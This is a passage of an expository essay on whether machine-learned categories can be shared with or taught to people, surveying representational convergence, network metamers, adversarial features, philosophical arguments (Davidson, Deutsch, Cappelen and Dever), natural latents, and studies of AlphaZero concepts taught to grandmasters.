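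Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a network to imitate human answers and used its output to adjust the other networks. On the broad questions, the adjusted networks scored 66–69%, above the human figure, because they predicted the majority's answer better than a typical person does. The adjustment also improved their results on most tests of learning a new category from one example. So human categories seem useful as well as familiar, although people had also chosen the labels in those tests.

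Language models also match human categories only in part. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to group more than 40 models' representations of 1,049 items. The items came from psychology experiments of the 1970s and belonged to 34 categories, such as bird and furniture. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. Size made little difference. A version of BERT, an older model, has 340 million adjustable weights and scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

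People also think that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The models captured little of this. For most of them, the correlation between human ratings and the similarity of an item to its category name was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues add that the models' clusters strike a more efficient balance than human categories between having few groups and keeping each group tight. I would give this less weight,

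 because k-means works by making groups tight in the model's own representation, which gives its clusters an advantage on that measure. And since language models learn from text that people wrote, the presence of human categories in them is poor evidence that those categories come from the world.

### Pictures that only a network confuses

Large differences between networks and people may not show up in tests that use ordinary pictures and words. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using metamers, which are physically different things that look or sound the same to an observer. For example, a screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and our eyes can't tell the mixture from pure yellow light.

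Networks have metamers too, because their layers discard information. Suppose a layer only adds up two pixels. A picture with values 3 and 5 and another with values 8 and 0 both give 8, and no later layer can distinguish them. To make a metamer of a photo, Feather and colleagues started with random noise and gradually adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity as the photo at a chosen layer. From that layer on, the network processes the two in nearly the same way and gives them the same label.

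People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers made from later layers, and little better than guessing on those from the last layers of all ten image networks. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results. Changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary pictures or sounds.

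Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that matter to people and to other networks. This is evidence against full convergence, at least among the networks of that time. One of these networks ranked first on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a high score for similarity to the brain doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Pictures like these hardly ever occur outside a laboratory, so two networks could group all ordinary photographs in the same way and still have quite different metamers.

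### Patterns that people miss

Networks also use patterns that people overlook. In the 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network learned from altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. It then correctly classified about 63% of ordinary pictures from a standard ten-category collection, where guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues also found signs that networks of different designs learn similar patterns of this kind, which would explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. If so, the networks converge on something that people don't share. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that convergence between models does not imply that people can interpret the result.

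It is unclear what these patterns are. Freiesleben reports that Boge takes them as a sign that networks can develop stand-ins for scientific concepts that people have never learned. Buckner suggested in 2020 that they may instead be artefacts, which arise from the way a system collects or processes its data. An artefact can still be useful to someone who understands it. For example, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance passes. It would be a mistake to think the siren itself had changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the ambulance's speed. If Buckner is right, scientists should find out where a pattern comes from before they trust or discard it.

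Other experiments strengthen the case for artefacts. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some altered pictures fool a network but are no use for training a new one, so not every alteration contains a predictive pattern. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. A real feature of cats or dogs ought to help those networks too. People may also be able to detect the patterns to some extent. In another 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

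### The double pendulum

Physicists already have a good set of variables for describing a double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another. They describe its state at any moment with four numbers: the angles of the two rods and how fast each angle is changing. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained a network to predict upcoming frames in videos of a double pendulum, without giving it any physics. They then estimated that its internal representation contained about 4.7 independent variables.

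This is close to four, but the variables were harder to recognise. When the researchers compressed the representation to four variables, they found that two corresponded loosely to the angles of the rods, but they couldn't identify the other two. Restarting the training gave the same number of variables but different ones each time.

The argument about size and brightness explains why. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles of the two rods from the vertical. Someone could equally well record θ₁ and

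*q* = θ₂ − θ₁

which is the angle of the second rod measured from the first. Adding θ₁ to *q* gives back θ₂, and the speeds at which the angles change convert in the same way, so nothing is lost. A network can predict the next frame from either set of four numbers. No smooth change of variables, however, turns four independent quantities into three or five. The number of variables is thus a fact about the pendulum, while the choice of variables is partly a matter of convenience. Physicists have reasons for their choice that the network's training did not include, such as wanting to use the same quantities for other pendulums.

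### What agreement between networks is evidence of

A category that several networks arrive at independently probably isn't a quirk of one training run. But large networks are seldom independent, because they learn from overlapping collections of pictures and text. For example, ten networks that learned from the same photographs of huskies and wolves might all use the snow in the background to tell the animals apart. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, which supports the hypothesis, concedes that complete independence is unattainable at this scale and that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open problem.

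Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a rival explanation. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems become alike to the extent that their data, design and goals overlap, and that there is no single best representation for all systems to approach. This fits the finding that materials models trained on the same data resemble each other most, and the tendency of many image networks to rely on texture where people rely on shape. The account's weakness is that it is hard to refute, since almost any amount of similarity could reflect some amount of overlap.

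Researchers also disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for a representation of reality. It adds that, on a more modest reading, models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but that it is then hard to avoid the stronger reading that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but says there is no good reason to treat that structure as a deeper reality behind the data.

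Even on the modest reading, agreement between networks can be evidence about the world. That evidence is stronger when the networks learn from different kinds of measurement, because an accident of lighting is unlikely to recur in captions, and a quirk of chemical notation is unlikely to recur in the positions of atoms. Image and language networks largely agree on broad categories but not on finer ones, so the broad categories have reasonable support and the finer ones have much less. Agreement between networks doesn't show that people could learn a category, because networks can agree on patterns that people have never noticed.

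## Could a machine have a category that no human can grasp?

Nobody has shown that such a category exists, but the general arguments that it couldn't exist have serious gaps. The question is hard partly because several things can stop people from grasping a category, and some are much easier to overcome than others. People who have never noticed a pattern may still be able to learn it, and instruments and computers can make up for weak senses and slow arithmetic.

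### Four obstacles

Sometimes people just lack a word for a category. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data, and finds a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, people only need to name it. But it might not fit any kind of cause they recognise, such as disease or violence, and then they would struggle to say even what sort of thing it was. They might still learn the category from examples, because the system sorts things into those with the factor and those without.

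A missing sense organ is a different obstacle. People can't feel magnetic fields, but they can use a compass to find north and work out which way to walk. If having a concept means being able to apply a category and reason with it, an instrument is often enough. It doesn't provide the experience of sensing the thing directly. Thomas Nagel argued in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that knowing how echolocation works doesn't tell us what it is like for the bat. Lacking that kind of experience would matter here only if a machine had experiences and its categories depended on them.

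Some categories may be too complex to hold in mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary program that scores borrowers from about 100,000 numbers, using some 150,000 connections between its units. Nobody could keep track of the whole calculation, and following it step by step might not explain the score. The book also describes an imaginary program that detects stop signs by responding to some property S of the photographs. S probably involves so many relations between pixels that no human mind could grasp it. However, a complicated calculation can produce a simple category. The network that separated huskies from wolves used snow as its category, although it did a great deal of arithmetic.

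The strangest obstacle is the lack of a shared logical form. "This patient has the factor" refers to a person and attributes something to them, and people can understand that structure before they know what the factor is. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-drawing AI that is free to improve its own methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, mix distances with times and political relations, and use symbols that each depend on all the others. Eventually people might not recognise the result as a map. Even a language model's English sentences might have an unfamiliar form, expressing something like limits on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

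If the map doesn't sort things into groups, though, it is some other kind of output, not a category that people have failed to grasp. Complexity therefore seems the more serious obstacle to grasping a machine's categories.

### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a way of thinking radically different from our own. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for understanding the world. Davidson assumes that people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.

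If we couldn't translate a language at all, we would need some reason to think that it was a language and not just noise. One suggested reason is that its sentences fit the world, which Davidson takes to mean that most of them are true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson objects that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, an English speaker can explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, but this explanation contains a translation of the sentence. If we couldn't translate any alien sentences, we wouldn't know what we were claiming when we called them true.

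Davidson questions whether we could discover an untranslatable language indirectly. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of sailing boat. Your friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. You can decide between these only by assuming that most of your friend's other beliefs are sensible. Davidson calls this assumption charity and argues that nobody can interpret a speaker without it. He concludes that we could never discover that someone's concepts were radically different from ours, because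 interpreting them requires broad agreement.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't rule out a single ungraspable category. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word for a group of things that no expression in another language picks out, as long as people can translate enough of the rest. The argument also concerns translation into the language we have now. Physics students learn words that they couldn't have translated beforehand, so people may be able to learn a category even if they can't yet translate it.

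In one of their two replies to Davidson, Cappelen and Dever argue that we might recognise that aliens were intelligent and were sorting objects, yet find that none of our categories matched theirs. This reply has limited force because Davidson already allows isolated mismatches, and only a great many would threaten his conclusion.

Their other reply is that Davidson's method depends on finding beliefs, desires and reasons for action, which an AI system may not have. Davidson's defenders could answer that such a system has no language, so there is nothing to translate. This defence would make his argument irrelevant to most machine-derived categories, because an algorithm can form categories without having beliefs, as k-means does when it sorts tissue into groups.

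### Can people explain anything that is explicable?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that people can explain anything that can have an explanation. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

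Deutsch says a category could be beyond human grasp for only two reasons. Our brains might be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Or our brains might lack something that no computer could supply. Deutsch thinks this second claim amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural.

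The point about speed and memory relies on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. One reader of the post objects that people lack both, and that a large enough shortage is as bad as a difference in kind. Another argues that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could work through every step of the loan program with a pencil and get the right score without any idea why it was right.

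A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion points out that he distinguishes explaining from computing. So he still has to show that no other mind could explain more than ours can. His comparison with the supernatural doesn't show this, because a category could have a good explanation that a machine could use and people couldn't. Physicists understand more than chimpanzees do without anything supernatural being involved. Deutsch needs the further claim that all minds able to explain things in general can explain the same things. In the quoted passages, he offers only a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, and says that he knows of no plausible argument for different levels of explainer.

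The history of science gives this guess some support, since people have repeatedly come to understand things that once looked impossible. But we would expect to remember those successes. Something that people couldn't think of might show up only as confusion that never went away.

### The case for limits

Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality probably extends beyond what people can conceive. He imagined a world in which nobody develops mentally beyond the age of nine. No one there could understand general relativity, but it could still be true. Someone there might use an argument like Davidson's to conclude that the idea of truths beyond their understanding made no sense, and they would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think our own position is different.

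In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn suggested that human minds may be closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

These comparisons make human limits plausible, but they can't settle whether such limits exist. Deutsch could answer that people have language, writing and mathematics, which monkeys lack, and that these are enough to remove the limits. Neither Nagel nor McGinn was discussing machines, which could make a category beyond human understanding more than hypothetical. If a machine could sort things by such a category, people could study which things it includes.

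In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) argues that deep-learning systems form abstractions for which people currently have no adequate mental representation, and that these abstractions work perfectly well without one. One example is AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. She calls the problem incommensurability, a term philosophers of science use for rival theories with no common measure. On this view, explaining a network to people means presenting in human terms something that did not form in those terms.

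The critic Shane Denson has since raised Davidson's argument in response to Fazi's work on language models. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that these models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. If so, Davidson's method faces a problem, because an interpreter normally works out what speakers mean by looking at the things around them. But abstractions that form independently of human thought may still be accessible to it. People might be able to learn AlphaGo Zero's abstractions, for example, even though they formed without human games.

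### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this disagreement into a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows people plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids.

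Both versions apply only to systems "within some explanatory complexity class". These classes would group intelligences by what they can explain, much as computer scientists treat two computers as equivalent when each can simulate the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining the classes to future work. Until someone defines them, the strong version is hard to refute, because its defenders could always put a system that humans can't understand in a higher class than ours.

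The weak version is easier to test, for example by measuring how much of the variation in a system's behaviour people can explain. But "most" still allows for alien concepts that matter a great deal. A medical system might use a concept that nobody understands, but only in one case out of a thousand. This would hardly change the share of its behaviour that people can explain, but it would matter if those were the cases in which the system recommended surgery.

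Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that research into how neural networks work depends on at least the weak version of the principle, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on. But they give no argument that either version is true, and the research's dependence on the weak version isn't evidence for it.

### Do better models have stranger concepts?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture about how concepts change as models improve. Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the inside of neural networks, commented that the account was pretty accurate. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Concepts then become clearer as models approach human ability. Beyond that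 point, Olah expected them to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

Olah used "alien" in a milder sense than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. In a comment on the post, he described abstractions that would be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them but increasingly hard to understand. A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on this curve. Olah called his answer wild speculation, but thought the program must have abstractions that Go players lack and hoped people could learn them with effort.

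The original evidence was Olah's finding that concepts in the image network InceptionV1 were clearer than those in the less capable AlexNet. Daniel Filan, in a later review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, thought this was weak support. The networks seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but nobody knew how the networks built them, and a wide enough search for pictures that strongly activate a single unit turns up bizarre images. Filan added that even a clear concept may be hard to find inside a network. People easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't work out the details of those concepts from the brain's wiring.

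Evidence since then is mixed, and little of it tests the part of the curve beyond human ability. The match between language models' clusters and human categories hardly depended on model size, which doesn't fit the idea that concepts become steadily more human as models grow. The metamers that people couldn't recognise show that image networks can differ greatly from people, but they don't show that people couldn't learn what the networks respond to. The post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* questions whether the curve, which seems to have been about image networks, applies to language models.

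Games offer a better test because programs have been stronger than people for years. Filan noted that Go players had changed their views about which corner sequences were good after seeing the programs play. People can therefore learn from a superhuman player's moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside the programs. The later study in which chess grandmasters tried to learn concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations bears more directly on this question.

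### Finding a near match

People may be able to work with a category even if they can't translate it. Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to do this. One, which they call bridging, is to find something in our language that corresponds to the machine's category closely enough to be useful.

Sometimes people can use a similar category in place of the machine's. For example, pathologists described one of the bowel cancer clusters as small clumps of tumour cells beside fat, which only approximates the cluster. In other cases, people may be able to describe part of what the machine represents, as they can describe part of what a painting shows.

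A bridge can even connect things with different logical forms. "Ouch!" is neither true nor false, so it has no exact translation into a statement, but "I am in pain" serves many of the same purposes. Someone faced with the incomprehensible map could ask what it helps the machine to do, and look for a human map that helps with the same thing. This is difficult because our ideas about what representations are for come from human life. We use representations to explain people's actions and to change one another's beliefs, and a machine's outputs may do neither.

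Sometimes people can describe a machine's category only by its purpose. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that lets a program accept and reject loans and gives it feedback only on the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what kind of loan the program accepts. "Loans that will improve the bank's finances" is true in a way, but it explains why the program uses its category, not what the category is. A human adviser who gave the same answer would seem to be hiding the method.

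A rule that nearly matches a program can also mislead people if the few cases where they differ are important. Suppose a rule that people understand agrees with a bank's lending program on 98 loans out of 100. If the other two are the largest loans, the rule could be a poor guide to how much money the program will earn or lose for the bank.

### The trouble with "gloobish"

People could add the machine's category to their own language instead of looking for a substitute. Cappelen and Dever call this integration, and use the invented word "gloobish" to show why it is harder than it looks. Suppose an AI system flashes a red light for some patients, and we call them gloobish, though nobody knows what they have in common.

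The easy way to do this is semantic deference, in which the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine. "Gloobish" then means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". With metasemantic deference, the machine determines what the word means but is not part of the meaning. If the machine is picking out property P, "gloobish" just means P.

Suppose that P is having a certain parasite, although nobody knows this yet. Ana has the parasite and the light flashes for her, so "Ana is gloobish" is true on both definitions. If nobody had built the machine, she wouldn't be gloobish under semantic deference, because there would be no light and therefore no feature that it picked out. She would still be gloobish under metasemantic deference, because she would still have the parasite, so only this definition makes "gloobish" a word for something about Ana herself.

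Anyone can define a word by semantic deference without learning anything. Cappelen and Dever propose the word "iliadic", which means whatever a certain Greek phrase from the *Iliad* means. Someone who knows no Greek can start using the word immediately, but understands the phrase no better than before.

Metasemantic deference gives us the category itself, and people often defer to one another in this way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they mean elms when they say "elm" because they leave it to experts to settle which trees are elms. In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system could in principle take the expert's place. But they later point out that deferring to someone may involve respecting them and believing that they know more. If machines don't have knowledge in the ordinary sense, we may be unable to defer to them in this way. Even if we can, this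 deference may not pass meanings from machines to people as it does between people.

It is also hard to say what P is. Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same data can disagree slightly about new cases, and that the properties they respond to may be very different even though the networks agree almost everywhere. This is Goodman's problem again, because "gloobish" could mean any of the many properties that fit the light's record so far.

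Even successful deference doesn't give people the full concept, since someone can mean elms by "elm" without being able to recognise one. Cappelen and Dever consider a more radical solution, based on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person always has it to hand and trusts its contents. If an AI system could be part of a doctor's mind in the same way, the doctor would share its concepts.

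As with Deutsch's pencil and paper, the question is whether the doctor understands the category or whether only the doctor and the machine together can use it. The difference shows when the machine breaks down, because a doctor who had learned the category could still recognise gloobish patients.

### When mathematics guarantees a translation

None of these arguments shows which particular concepts two minds must be able to share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that shows this for some cases. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents.

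Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once Λ is known, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose red or blue, then takes two cards of that colour, X₁ and X₂, and writes a separate random number from 1 to 6 on each. Alice explains the cards using their colour. Once she knows the colour, she can learn nothing more about one card by looking at the other, so the colour meets the mediation condition. She can also find out the colour from either card alone, so the colour meets the redundancy condition.

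Now suppose Bob keeps track of both the colour and the number on the first card. Alice can recover her latent from his by ignoring the number. If Bob tracked only the number, the chance that both cards were red would still be 1/2, whereas for independent cards it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. His latent would therefore fail to explain why the colours match. Any latent that does explain this must contain the colour.

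The guarantee fails if Alice's latent consists of the colour and the first card's number. Nobody can work out that number from the second card, and Bob can explain the link between the cards without it. Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result that, if both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice's must be natural for her to be sure of recovering it from any latent Bob might use. If both latents are natural, each agent can recover the other's.

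Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will probably give the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

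A more realistic example is the temperature of a gas. You can measure it from any moderately large part of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one part give you almost no information about a distant part. An alien physicist or a neural network that fully explained the link between the two parts would therefore need something from which we could recover the temperature.

The unnamed cause of falling lifespans could qualify too. Suppose hospital records and bird counts each show whether the cause is present, and nothing else connects them. A person who made the same predictions as the machine and could fully explain why the records and counts vary together would already have the information needed to define the cause.

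But people want to learn from machines mainly when machines predict things that people can't. In those cases Alice and Bob don't start with the same predictions, so the guarantee doesn't apply until people can make the machine's predictions too. Many observations also have no natural latent connecting them. Even where the theorem applies, it proves that a translation exists but not that it is short enough for anyone to follow, so a category could meet the theorem's conditions and still be too complex for a person to understand.

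## Can people learn to apply a category that a machine discovered?

People can learn some categories from machines, though most of the careful evidence comes from puzzles and board games. In a typical experiment, people study what a machine has found, then try to apply it to new cases. This training has helped people apply some rules and made them worse at applying others. In one study, four chess champions became better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but it is less clear whether they learned new concepts.

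### Michie's three levels

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbols, such as rules a person can read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would by studying only the data.

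The comparison at the end of that definition matters because people often improve just by practising. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

effect = (average score after studying the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying only the examples)

If the first group gets 80% of new cases right and the second gets 65%, the explanation raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. A negative difference means the explanation lowered accuracy.

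*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaGo is only a weak learner on this scale, because it plays superbly but explains nothing. Michie also thought that people could follow an explanation only if it fell within a "human window". *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes this window as the biological limit on how much people's brains can compute and store.

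In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first experiment on the ultra-strong level. They disguised the family relation "grandparent" as made-up chemistry. A program, Metagol, learned the rule from a table of facts and a few examples. In the undisguised version, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y, where a parent is a father or a mother. People couldn't work out the disguised rule from the examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's definition.

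So people can understand a rule that they failed to find for themselves. But everyone already knows what a grandparent is, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn a category that nobody had before. Another of Muggleton and colleagues' experiments suggests that familiarity matters. They gave 78 students definitions of family relations labelled only "p" and asked seven questions about each. Students who recognised one of the relations as "ancestor" got an average of 5.75 of its seven questions right, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. The abler students may have done better at both tasks, or recognising the relation may have made the questions easier, which couldn't happen with an entirely new category.

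### Explanations can make people worse

Most people already play noughts and crosses well, so Ai and colleagues disguised it as a game about capturing islands. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into words and pictures. One group of 29 people saw these explanations alongside practice positions, while another 29 saw similar positions and the right answers but no explanations.

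The program's rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. You can win in two moves if your first leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, because your opponent can't win immediately and can block only one of your pairs. People who had studied this rule did better than those who had only practised.

The rule for winning in three moves is longer. You make a move that creates one pair, and after your opponent blocks it, you need to be in a position where the two-move rule applies. The group that studied this explanation did worse on three-move positions afterwards. Nobody in either group described the three-move strategy well in writing, which suggests that people had learned only part of the rule.

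Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps people only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to use than working out the answer directly. The second condition would explain why the lessons didn't help with one-move wins, since spotting a winning square is as easy as following a rule for finding one.

The evidence for harm is fairly thin. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and this comparison included only the 58 people with middling starting scores. Still, half-learning a complicated rule could plausibly be worse than relying on one's own judgement.

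*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations written by language models help people find a fault in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to ruling out half the remaining possibilities, whatever its result. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the explanations to help the researchers choose which to use. They rated them higher than the handwritten ones from earlier experiments. But among 144 people, those who read the chosen explanations did no better than those who had only practised.

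Short explanations written by experts seemed to help people who had started well. That result comes from an exploratory analysis of 56 people split between three conditions, so it needs to be replicated. The language models were from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may teach better. Even if they do, a high rating for an explanation is still poor evidence that anyone will learn from it.

### Finding something in AlphaZero to teach

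The rules in these experiments fit into a few lines of text. Schut and colleagues took on the harder task of finding chess concepts that the world's best players didn't have and teaching those concepts without words.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. The difference in these positions probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

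For each position, the researchers looked for a concept vector as described earlier, by contrasting the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They used several rejected lines, some of which branched off later than others, because a vector may separate one pair of lines by luck.

The earlier example shows how this helps. The chosen line gave (4, 3), the rejected one gave (2, 2), and the smallest vector with a gap of at least 1 was (0.5, 0). If a second rejected line gives (4, 1), that vector fails because it scores this line and the chosen one equally, at 2. The smallest vector with a gap of at least 1 in both comparisons is (0.25, 0.5), which scores the chosen line 2.5 and each rejected line 1.5. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers required the chosen line to score no higher than the rejected ones.

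Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they apply to only one position or represent things that players already know. The researchers removed these with two filters.

The first stage tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on examples of a concept learned to handle new examples faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

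The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions along which the internal representations of each set varied. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the directions from the human games could. For example, suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), and the main direction in human games is (1, 0). The best reconstruction from AlphaZero's direction is (0, 4), with a squared error of 3² = 9. The best from the human direction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 4² = 16. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7. The real filter used many directions, and a concept's score had to be positive however many of them the researchers used.

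The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

The novelty filter compares only games, so it would count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but never play it. They may avoid such an idea because it is too risky against a human opponent, perhaps, or takes too long to calculate. Schut and colleagues chose this measure because asking people whether a chess idea is new is unlikely to settle the question, since almost any idea resembles an older one when described in words.

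### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were the students. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. Counting the repeats, each player looked at 36 to 48 puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

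| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. (For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues give a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16, or 44%, better than 7 out of 15.)

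One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that involves using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces. In one of the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking the opponent into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which justified the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

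In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to advance and give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common or why they should form a single concept.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A concept that AlphaZero can pass on to a weaker version of itself may still be hard for a person to learn from four examples. Some sets of puzzles may also have been harder than others, and Schut and colleagues mention that a player may have overthought the answers.

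### Did the lessons cause the improvement?

The improvement is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too low, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be less than about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero. A cruder check, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show a rise about one time in 18.

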